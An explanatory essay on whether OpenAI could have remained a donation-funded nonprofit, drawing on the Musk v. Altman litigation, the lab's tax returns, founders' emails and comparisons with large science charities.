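# Could OpenAI have stayed a nonprofit research lab?

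## What would staying a pure nonprofit have meant?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and lived on donations of money and computing for a little over three years. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and by May 2026 the business was worth $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's leaders defend the change by arguing that donors could never have paid for enough compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. Critics reply that a charity gave up its purpose to stay in a race. Both sides rely on a claim about what OpenAI would have become if it had gone on living on donations.

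### From charity to public benefit corporation

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit. Much of what outsiders know about its early years comes from a lawsuit Musk later brought. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order in that case (available as FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*) sets out a factual record that the parties mostly accept. The founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They agreed that the organisation would seek to open-source its technology and would not exist for anyone's private gain.

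A charity seemed enough at the time. OpenAI (2024) later wrote that it had expected progress to come from top researchers' ideas and had thought supercomputing clusters less important. The laboratory had no products or commercial revenue.

During 2017 the founders came to think that AGI would take more capital than donors would give, and they quarrelled over what to do. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow", but insisted that it remain a philanthropic endeavour. In September he told the others to do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding them until they committed themselves. Altman and Brockman assured him that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, and in November Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk ways to raise more in donations. But in his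 private notes that month, Brockman wrote "we truly want the b-corp" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose). Musk left the board in February 2018. By the end of August Altman had sent him draft terms for a new company.

OpenAI announced that company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It was a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit, and investors and employees could receive returns only up to a fixed limit. The limit was high. OpenAI's own witness testified that it was "north of $250 billion", and only returns beyond it would go to the nonprofit. That spring the laboratory became part of the company, which took on all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property.

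Investors put in a little over $100 million at first. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Under the deal, Microsoft would also build a supercomputer for OpenAI's training work and be its only supplier of cloud computing. It also received an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, and OpenAI could not open-source that model during that time. Microsoft agreed to invest another $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

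The present structure dates from October 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. It argued that investors at the scale it now needed wanted ordinary shares. Under that plan, the corporation would have run and controlled the business, while the nonprofit hired a staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. But after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit kept control of the new OpenAI Group PBC, took the name OpenAI Foundation and held equity worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone*, by the board's chair (Taylor, 2025). Taylor also wrote that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit". A nonprofit is still at the top of the structure,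 but OpenAI in 2018 was a nonprofit in a much stricter sense.

### What American law allows a nonprofit to do

Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, under which OpenAI, Inc. obtained its exemption, forbids a charity to pass its net earnings to insiders or private shareholders, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. A charity may still earn a surplus. It may charge for what it makes, though it generally owes tax on income from a business unrelated to its purpose. It may pay salaries, including high ones if they are reasonable for the work, and it may borrow, hold investments and own companies outright. It cannot sell shares in itself, because no one can own part of a charity and profit from that stake later.

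Musk gave to OpenAI mostly through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants. His agreements with the sponsors described the contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable", and in return he could expect a tax deduction. Microsoft, by contrast, invested $1 billion and got a claim on up to $20 billion of profits. A charity can't offer investors a share of profits in its own name, so it has to create or own another entity that can.

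Even then, the charity can lose its tax exemption if it operates for private benefit. OpenAI's leaders knew of this risk. In February 2022, according to the FindLaw text, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk".

A nonprofit doesn't have to be funded by donations. A hospital can be a charity and get almost all its income from fees. OpenAI, Inc. could lawfully have stayed a charity with no investors, sold access to its models and kept whatever it earned for research. It could also control a company with investors, as it later did. Here, "pure nonprofit" has the narrower meaning of an organisation funded by gifts, grants and donated computing, with no investors and no subsidiary that can pay out profits. OpenAI fitted that description until March 2019. Its dealings with Microsoft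 were consistent with it, since in 2016 Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing in exchange for being named as a sponsor.

### What the court decided

Musk sued in August 2024. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by using gifts for a purpose other than the one they were given for, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. His demands included $150 billion for a charitable trust and the unwinding of OpenAI's for-profit structure (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no one had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

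The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

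The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued in time. Jurors found that he had not, so they did not need to go further, and the headline of Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) indicates that they didn't. No court has decided whether the 2019 change was wrong. In January, Gonzalez Rogers had found a genuine factual dispute over whether Musk gave on the condition that OpenAI stay open-source and nonprofit, and that dispute remains open.

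A ruling for either side would not have settled whether OpenAI could have stayed a nonprofit. The claim of breach depended on what donors and founders had agreed, not on whether donations could have kept OpenAI competitive. A founder may break a promise whether or not he could have afforded to keep it. The suit's lasting value for this question is in the documents and testimony it made public.

Musk immediately said he would appeal, but a party can normally appeal only when the whole case has ended, and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still before the same judge. On 19 May his lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of 10 August 2026, the judge had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to a docket review in Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas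 de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his statement that he would appeal. A settlement could end the matter first. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator, whose role covers "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment" (quoted in MLex, 2026), which seems to include the nonprofit claims. This case is separate from an appeal by Musk's company xAI over trade secrets and from an antitrust suit in Texas set for trial in March 2027.

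### What would have counted as success

In 2015 OpenAI stated its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This wording presents freedom from investors as an advantage in the work and doesn't mention being first or biggest. But the founders privately wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI, so the early OpenAI did care who won.

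OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 Charter that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. But the Charter has a clause on the need for technical leadership, which weighs against leaving that work to others. When OpenAI created the capped-profit company, it restated the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and planned to pursue it "primarily" by attempting to build AGI, which still left room for other approaches.

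On these terms, a laboratory could have succeeded without ever training the best model in the world. If its researchers had found a way to make AI systems safer, and the leading developers had adopted it, that alone would have at least partly met the Charter's condition. But the Charter's wording is so loose that almost any productive laboratory could claim to have helped someone. A convincing claim would need evidence that other developers built something differently because of the laboratory's work.

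### The alternative history

In this counterfactual, OpenAI does not create a subsidiary that investors can own, in March 2019 or later. Everything before then stays the same: Musk has already left the board, the staff and their research are in place, and the leaders believe that they need billions of dollars. Without the subsidiary, there is no first investors' round, no money from Microsoft, no supercomputer built on Microsoft's terms, no exclusive licence and no employees' share of future profits. Gifts, grants and discounted computing remain possible.

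No one can observe what would have happened, but scholars have developed ways to judge conjectures about it. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out several in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), a collection by political scientists and other scholars. One is to change as little of the known record as possible. Another is to state the steps that lead from the change to its supposed result, and to check that they are compatible with the change and with one another. The steps should also imply something about other cases, so that they can be tested against evidence.

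The scenario should change as little history as possible. This excludes the version most favorable to the nonprofit, in which Musk stays and keeps giving large sums, because it would mean undoing the quarrel of 2017 as well as the decision of 2019. A draft of the company's terms existed by August 2018, so something has to stop the company from being formed. The smallest change is probably a refusal by the nonprofit's board. An objection from a state attorney general would also work, but it would have alarmed donors and so changed the fundraising that the scenario is meant to estimate. A board refusal would have left in charge several people who had wanted the company, and some of them might have quit. This is conjecture, as any version of the scenario would be.

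Without investors, OpenAI would have had less money and therefore less compute. Its models would then have been weaker or arrived later, giving it less say in how others build and govern AI. Any of these steps might fail. A government or a cloud company might have donated computing on a large scale, or better methods might have made up for some of the shortage. University laboratories and nonprofit model builders are comparable cases because they have worked under similar limits.

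OpenAI's founders are on record as fearing in 2017 that donations would fall short. OpenAI's 2024 claim that it needed far more capital than it could have obtained from donors is a counterfactual estimate, made in a post that argued for a further restructuring. The same post gives the estimate behind the 2019 decision, which was that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. Only keeping pace with other developers for three or five years might have cost a good deal less. However, OpenAI added that it had since come to need more capital than it had imagined, so its earlier estimate was, if anything, low.

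As a pure nonprofit, OpenAI could have ended up in one of three positions, which people often conflate when they argue about it. It might have stayed at the frontier, among the few developers able to build the most capable general AI systems of the day. It might have followed with a lag, matching those systems months or years later. Or it might have become marginal, so far behind that leading developers and governments could ignore its models and findings. Its position could also have changed over time. A budget that kept it at the frontier in 2019 might have left it a follower by 2021 and marginal by 2023. The frontier that a donation-funded OpenAI had to match would still have advanced, but not exactly as it did, because OpenAI's own products helped set the pace.

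## How strong was OpenAI while it lived on donations?

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that donors had committed $1 billion. From 2016 to 2020, the nonprofit received about $133.2 million in contributions, according to its tax returns, which OpenAI (2025) cited in a court motion.

In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them that would sound "hopeless" compared to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give, so the announced figure depended heavily on his promise.

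In December 2024 OpenAI said it had received $137 million in cash donations, slightly more than the figure in the court motion, perhaps because the two totals cover different years. It also listed computing credits and discounts of $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Together these exceed $100 million, almost as much as the cash. This slightly overstates the value of the computing help, because large customers rarely pay list price.

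The companies wanted something in return for the computing they offered. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. In exchange, OpenAI was to promote Azure and try out Microsoft's software. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous". Within four days, Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and offered a $50 million deal that either side could end at any time.

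### Musk's share

In 2023 Musk wrote on X that he had donated $100 million. In his complaint against OpenAI, he put the sum at more than $44 million in cash, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In April 2026 he testified, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million" (Los Angeles Times, *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI*, 2026).

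The judge also used $38 million. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* breaks it down into payments of $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million of office rent, which Musk paid until September 2020. OpenAI's figures, "less than $45M" and less than a third of $137 million, are upper limits, so they are compatible with his testimony. Musk also gave through intermediaries and paid the rent for years after leaving the board, so the total depends on which payments one counts and the cutoff date. That probably explains the gap between $38 million and $44 million, but not the $100 million figure, since OpenAI reported only $97 million from all its donors up to the end of 2018.

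Musk also claimed to have supplied most of OpenAI's early funding, and the figures support that claim. He gave about $28 million of his $38 million before he left the board in February 2018, which equals about 60 percent of the contributions OpenAI reported for 2016 and 2017. But his share over the five years to 2020 was below 30 percent, because other donors gave much more from 2018 on.

### What the tax returns show

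American charities file a yearly public return, Form 990. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's returns.

| Year | Income | Spending | Salaries within spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 31.9 | 3.3 | not comparable | 30.8 |

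Almost all of OpenAI's income came from gifts. Income jumped in 2018 partly because a donor paid $20 million pledged in 2017, according to a note in OpenAI's *Schedule O*. If the pledge is counted in 2017, income was about $53 million that year and fell to $30 million in 2018.

The last full year of the donation-funded laboratory was 2018. OpenAI moved its staff into the new company in spring 2019, and the company's spending doesn't appear on the charity's return, so the 2019 figures don't show what a year of research cost.

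OpenAI had spent nearly everything it received and had little in reserve. Its assets in 2016 included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. When Musk withheld money during the quarrel in late 2017, the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

Compute is harder to find in the accounts. For 2017 OpenAI reported about $7.9 million of cloud computing, a little over a quarter of its spending. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* sets out the 2018 return line by line. Pay and benefits came to $15.4 million, and rent, legal fees, travel and the other labelled costs to about $5.3 million. The remaining $30.8 million or so, 60 percent of the year's spending, has no label. Most of it was probably compute, since it's hard to think of anything else on which a laboratory of about 100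 people would have spent so much. If so, OpenAI's computing bill roughly quadrupled in a year. OpenAI used more compute than the bill reflects, because discounts lower the price and charities don't normally report donated services as income on this form.

### What the laboratory produced

Much of OpenAI's early work was in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In April 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a free collection of test tasks such as balancing a pole, playing Atari games and moving simulated robots. The tasks shared a programming interface, so researchers could run one algorithm on many of them and compare results with one another. Gym became a standard tool in universities and companies. Building it took mainly the time of a few engineers, so even a small laboratory could influence how others worked by giving away software.

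In July 2017, John Schulman and his colleagues published proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a single large update can ruin a system that was playing well. PPO guards against this by comparing how likely the system is to take an action before and after an update. If the action turned out better than expected, the algorithm rewards the system for choosing it more often, but only until the ratio of the new probability to the old one reaches a limit, typically 1.2. A similar limit applies to actions that turned out badly. The method was simple and worked on many tasks, and the original tests were small enough for a university to repeat. DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, adopted it almost at once. That same month, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used an earlier version to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles.

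OpenAI's most expensive known project was a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. In August 2017 the system, which had learned by playing against copies of itself, beat a leading professional, Danylo Ishutin, in a one-on-one version of the game. This was a real achievement in a game with hidden information and fast decisions, but the one-on-one version leaves out teamwork and most of the strategy. Sutskever had told Musk in July that unconventional play could no longer beat the bot, but ordinary players were beating it that way within weeks of the public match.

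The five-player system, OpenAI Five, was the harder test. In August 2018 it beat a team that OpenAI ranked in the 99.95th percentile of players, but it lost to professionals later that month. It beat the world champions in April 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI had created the capped-profit company, so that win belongs only partly to the donation years. The system used essentially the same PPO algorithm on far more hardware, about 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs, the graphics chips used for most AI training. At 2018 cloud prices, this would have cost very roughly $1 million a month. OpenAI Five showed that a known method could achieve much more with more compute, which helped convince OpenAI's leaders that they would need a lot more of it.

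The language work was much cheaper. In June 2018 Alec Radford and three colleagues presented the first GPT, a model with 117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They first trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted it to tasks such as answering questions. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tests. The training took about a month on eight GPUs, which would cost perhaps $20,000 or less at cloud prices, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

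GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. It led on seven of eight standard tests of language prediction without being trained for them, and it could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI didn't publish the cost, but the final training run probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the earlier experiments probably cost more. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it feared misuse, which started a long argument among researchers about what labs should publish.

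The work that led to ChatGPT took a small part of the budget. Donations could easily pay for the first two GPT models, but this doesn't show that they could have paid for the later ones, which cost far more.

Some projects fell short. In July 2017, Sutskever predicted that the lab would "completely solve" adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) by the end of August, but nobody has solved them yet. He also expected a physical robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube that September, but it took until October 2019.

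### Was this frontier work?

The founders compared OpenAI mainly with Google, which owned DeepMind and had a second large research group, Google Brain. OpenAI had about 55 people in July 2017 and around 100 by March 2019, while DeepMind already had several hundred. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating costs for 2016 were around $250 million, excluding compute. OpenAI spent $11.2 million in total in 2016, less than a twentieth as much.

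The gap in hardware was wider. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, compared with OpenAI's 600. He was an outsider to Google and was asking for money to buy more GPUs, so his estimate may be too high, but OpenAI would have been far behind even if Google Brain had only 10,000.

Brockman nonetheless thought that OpenAI compared well. In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, printed in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he wrote that the previous five years had produced two major demonstrations of working systems, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota player. He also called OpenAI's team the most "talent dense" in the field. He was replying to Musk's claim that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", so he had a strong reason to present OpenAI favorably.

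The case was generous to OpenAI. AlphaZero had taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and beaten the strongest programs in all three, while OpenAI had mastered a cut-down version of one game. Brockman also listed eight research breakthroughs popular with specialists, but OpenAI had made none of them. Three were the earlier work of people who had since joined, which is decent evidence of the staff's quality but little evidence of what they had done at OpenAI.

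Karpathy had sent Musk a count of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference. Google had 83, and the top American universities had 20 to 30 each. Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its people to write papers. This is a fair objection to counting papers, though OpenAI's standing then rests on a few large results.

The best of those results came after he wrote. GPT was an important advance in June 2018, but it used the transformer, a model design that Google researchers had published a year before. In October, Google's BERT beat it on many of the same tests. GPT-2 then put OpenAI ahead in generating text. In games, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of StarCraft II, a game of comparable difficulty, in December 2018, though it lost a live rematch to one of them the next month. On this record, OpenAI was at the frontier in language and close to it in reinforcement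 learning when it created the company. It never matched DeepMind's breadth, and it had far less capacity than Google to repeat a success and scale it up.

In June 2017, Sutskever gave Musk an explanation of how a laboratory with so much less money could get that far. Until recently, researchers had not been able to make hundreds of GPUs work efficiently on a single experiment, so a company with a huge cluster could run more experiments than a university but not much bigger ones. In his view, nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly. Now that researchers could combine the machines, he thought the cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. If he was right, OpenAI did its donation-funded work during the last years in which a small budget was enough, and its success up to 2019 is weak evidence that it could have continued on donations.

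### Two more years of money

On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk, in an update on the laboratory's work, that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". Taken at face value, this means that OpenAI's leaders created the company three months later because they expected a shortage, not because money was about to run out. They could have put off the decision, perhaps until late 2020.

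But it is hard to see from the accounts how the nonprofit could have lasted two years. At the end of 2018 it had $18.9 million in cash, according to Siviq, enough for four to five months at that year's rate of spending. Two years at that rate would have cost $103 million, even without growth. With all $33.6 million in contributions that OpenAI reported for 2019, the cash would still have lasted only about a year.

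Altman must therefore have been counting on something else. It could have been pledges, further computing credits or gifts he was confident of getting, or it could have been investors' money. It isn't clear from the email which he meant. He had sent Musk draft terms for the company in August, and the first investors put in over $100 million the next year, which would have covered most of the gap. If he was already including investors' money, we can learn little from his estimate about how long donations would have lasted.

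On either reading, OpenAI faced no emergency in December 2018. It had just had its best year for gifts received and was planning to expand. But nine days after Altman's email, Musk wrote to the founders that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was zero: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Both men could have been right, since running a laboratory of 100 people took a small fraction of the money Musk thought was needed to compete with Google.

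## How much could it have raised without investors?

### What the founders expected

In September 2017, OpenAI's leaders disagreed by a factor of about ten over how much donors might give. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions and was unsure about anything beyond that. He also said that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board, was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might give a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky hadn't committed to giving it.

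These figures come from a 22 September email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, in which Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the laboratory, relayed to Musk what Altman had told her. The $100 million is therefore Altman's guess about Karnofsky's intentions. None of the estimates has a time period, and $300 million in one year is very different from $300 million over six. Two days before the email, Musk had said he would stop giving until the others committed themselves, so all three had a reason to sound hopeful about the nonprofit.

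Brockman and Sutskever hoped to raise almost as much from donors as they had wanted from investors. In August, after a long conversation with them, Zilis thought a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. They expected a data centre alone to cost $100 million. Donations on the scale they hoped for could have paid for one, but Sutskever also expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially every year.

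In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that talks with possible backers had shown an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments" among the same people. He still wanted to try to remain a nonprofit, because he considered the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". But he also wanted to grow from 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020. OpenAI spent about half a million dollars per employee in 2018, including computing. At that rate, 900 people would have cost about $450 million a year, even with no increase in compute per person.

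Altman's forecast of tens of millions proved right. In 2026 he testified that he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable donors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He seems to have meant the period after Musk stopped his quarterly gifts, since the nonprofit's 2018 income was also $50 million.

Brockman and Sutskever's higher forecast is harder to judge because it depended on a fundraising effort that OpenAI barely made. By January 2018 the founders were planning a sale of digital tokens, and by late March Altman was designing an investment with capped returns. Donations were therefore the main plan for about four months, while universities often spend five years or more on a large campaign. People who were willing to donate but preferred to invest also had a reason to wait once they heard that they might soon be able to invest. Donations in 2018 were therefore probably smaller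 than they would have been if OpenAI had ruled out investors, though no one knows by how much.

### Billionaires and foundations

Musk gave far less than he promised in 2015. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him in court to admit that he hadn't contributed $1 billion, he at first avoided answering yes or no, saying that he had started to lose trust in the team and had also contributed his reputation and ideas (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026)). In the counterfactual he has already left the board, so OpenAI can count on him for little more than the office rent.

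Musk's departure also made it harder to ask other people for money. Altman testified that people wondered how OpenAI would fund itself and whether Musk would "take a vengeance on us" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Altman was rich and gave $3.75 million early on, but he couldn't replace a donor who had been giving $20 million a year.

It isn't clear how many other billionaires the founders asked. In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that he would approach someone at Sun Valley, a yearly gathering of media and technology executives in Idaho. The name is redacted in the published message, and the emails don't mention a result.

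Open Philanthropy is the best evidence that a donor might have given more to a pure nonprofit. It was funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. But a gift of $100 million would have been a big increase, because the foundation's grants to all causes then totaled at most a few hundred million dollars a year. Karnofsky's objection to the company also had limits, since the draft announcement of March 2019 still listed him as a director.

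### Computing from the cloud companies

Donated compute seems well suited to a charity whose largest expense is computing, but Microsoft's 2016 offer came with conditions. Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for $10 million, a discount worth $50 million to OpenAI over three years, or about $17 million a year. Under the draft terms, OpenAI would have had to promote Azure, pay the full $10 million even if it used less, and test three Microsoft software products and send feedback. Altman would also have had to appear with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at a public launch.

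Musk proposed that Microsoft donate spare machines without a contract, so either side could stop at any time. Altman replied that OpenAI had originally wanted just that, but its team "wanted more certainty that capacity will be available". A large training run can occupy hundreds or thousands of machines for weeks, so a laboratory that depends on spare ones may have to stop halfway. Reserved machines are much more useful, but a cloud company that sets them aside can't rent them to anyone else and will usually want something in return. Either side could end the deal Microsoft finally offered at any time, so it didn't give the team that certainty.

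Discounts also become harder to get as the bill grows. Nadella testified that Microsoft could no longer afford them "once the bill started going up", and that an investment that might earn a return was easier to accept, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Microsoft's annual profit was tens of billions of dollars, so he presumably meant that he couldn't justify the cost to shareholders. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the jury that most people at the company had been "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims (O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*), so it's hard to imagine them approving a $1 billion gift.

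Microsoft might well have approved smaller discounts. It wanted to catch up with Google in AI research, and in December 2018 Altman was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Competition between cloud companies could have kept discounts at tens of millions of dollars a year for some time.

Companies might also have paid for access. Zilis wrote in March 2018 that four or five large corporations were interested in an investment with returns capped at 50 times their money, and that they seemed willing "just for access reasons". If she was right, some of them might have paid for early access to research without a share of profits, as companies do when they sponsor university laboratories. OpenAI doesn't appear to have tried this. A laboratory that publishes most of its work has little to offer sponsors exclusively, and a charity that kept its best results for paying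 companies would have risked breaking the rules on private benefit.

### Governments

On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded the other founders an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of that year, a for-profit company from 2018, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)". This is the clearest first-hand evidence that the founders considered government support, though Brockman expected it to come after investors, not in place of them.

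The evidence that Altman asked for public money is second-hand. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a report that he told American officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and used this claim to argue for billions in funding. Intelligence agencies reportedly found no evidence of such a project, and one official called the story a "sales pitch". No document from Altman or the officials has confirmed the account.

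According to The New Yorker, as summarised in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, Brockman suggested playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Executives reportedly dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous", but former employees stand by it. If the former employees are right, staff objections alone would have ruled out some of the money a government might have offered.

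None of this shows how much OpenAI could have raised through an ordinary application for public money. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced up to $2 billion for AI over several years, but it planned to spread this over many projects and contractors. In 2020 the National Science Foundation began funding the first national AI research institutes, giving each about $20 million over five years. A grant of that size would have added about $4 million a year to OpenAI's budget, less than a tenth of what it spent in 2018.

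Governments pay for very expensive scientific machines. The member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory, give it more than $1 billion a year, and Sutskever had compared big computers to particle accelerators in a 2017 email. Such projects usually need years of lobbying and broad agreement among scientists that the machine is worth building. In 2019 most AI researchers did not agree that much larger models deserved public money on that scale, and a private charity with a self-appointed board would have been an odd recipient. A large public programme was possible, but it would probably have come too late to replace Microsoft's first investment.

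### Licences and tokens

OpenAI could also have raised money through sales, such as by licensing its technology. In the March 2019 draft announcement, it said it was open to licensing as long as this didn't distract from research. A lab that relied mainly on such income would no longer be a pure nonprofit in the sense used here, but a little licensing income alongside donations would hardly change its character.

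OpenAI had little to license at the time. It gave away its software, published its papers and began selling access to a language model only in 2020. Press reports put its 2022 revenue at about $30 million, after years of development on computers that investors had paid for. A poorer laboratory would probably have earned less. Karpathy had also warned Musk that building a product from scratch "would steal focus from AI research", and the harm to the nonprofit's research might have outweighed the income.

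The cryptocurrency plan looked like a faster way to raise money. OpenAI would hold an initial coin offering (ICO), creating digital tokens and selling them to the public. Zilis described the offering as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would presumably have received some claim on future computing. On 21 January 2018 Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about unintended effects. Ten days later Musk refused to support the plan and predicted "a massive loss of credibility". Brockman replied that the founders' own thinking had moved the same way, and they had dropped the plan by late March.

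The emails don't mention a target, but an ICO could have raised a large sum. Filecoin, a project that sold tokens for future data storage, raised about $250 million in 2017. The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion in early 2018, but American regulators sued, and it later agreed to return most of the money. OpenAI might have faced the same trouble. Most people who buy tokens hope to resell them at a profit, which makes them investors, so an estimate of what OpenAI could have raised without investors shouldn't include an ICO.

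### What the largest science charities spend

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, made the case for philanthropy by asking Altman, "You know that Stanford raised $3 billion, right?" The Mendocino Voice's account of the exchange doesn't give a time period. Even with one, the comparison would be weak, because Stanford asks a huge number of alumni and other supporters to fund scholarships, hospitals and buildings as well as research. Foundations and institutes that have funded science for decades are better comparisons.

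The closest comparison is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which employs leading biologists at universities across the United States. Around 2018 it spent roughly $600 million a year on research. Wellcome, a British foundation that supports health research, spent over $1 billion in a typical year. The Gates Foundation paid out about $5 billion a year, but most of it went to health and development programmes in poor countries. The Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts, had a budget of several hundred million dollars, much of it from government grants. The Broad family gave it about $700 million over its first ten years, an average of $70 million a year.

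These yearly sums are much smaller than the endowments behind them. HHMI had about $20 billion, but an endowment is meant to last, and a charity that regularly spends much more than its investments earn will eventually run out of money. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, and HHMI, which falls under a separate rule for medical research organisations, must spend at least 3.5 percent.

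An endowment of $1 billion that pays out 5 percent a year provides $50 million annually. If donors had paid the whole $1 billion announced in 2015 and OpenAI had invested it, the income would have supported OpenAI at its 2018 level of spending indefinitely, but left no money for growth. Spending $500 million a year on the same terms would have required an endowment of $10 billion. If donors had instead let OpenAI spend the capital, $1 billion would have provided $200 million a year for five years.

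HHMI, Wellcome and the Gates Foundation all grew out of fortunes their founders made in business, rather than from yearly appeals. They show that philanthropy can fund science at more than half a billion dollars a year for decades if a donor first gives a fortune. Musk's 2015 promise was the closest OpenAI came to such a gift, and he had already withdrawn.

### What witnesses said about necessity

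Altman told the jury that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. When Molo brought up Stanford, Altman replied that he didn't believe he could have got $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy. *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* words his reply slightly differently, but in both versions he was talking about the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the business.

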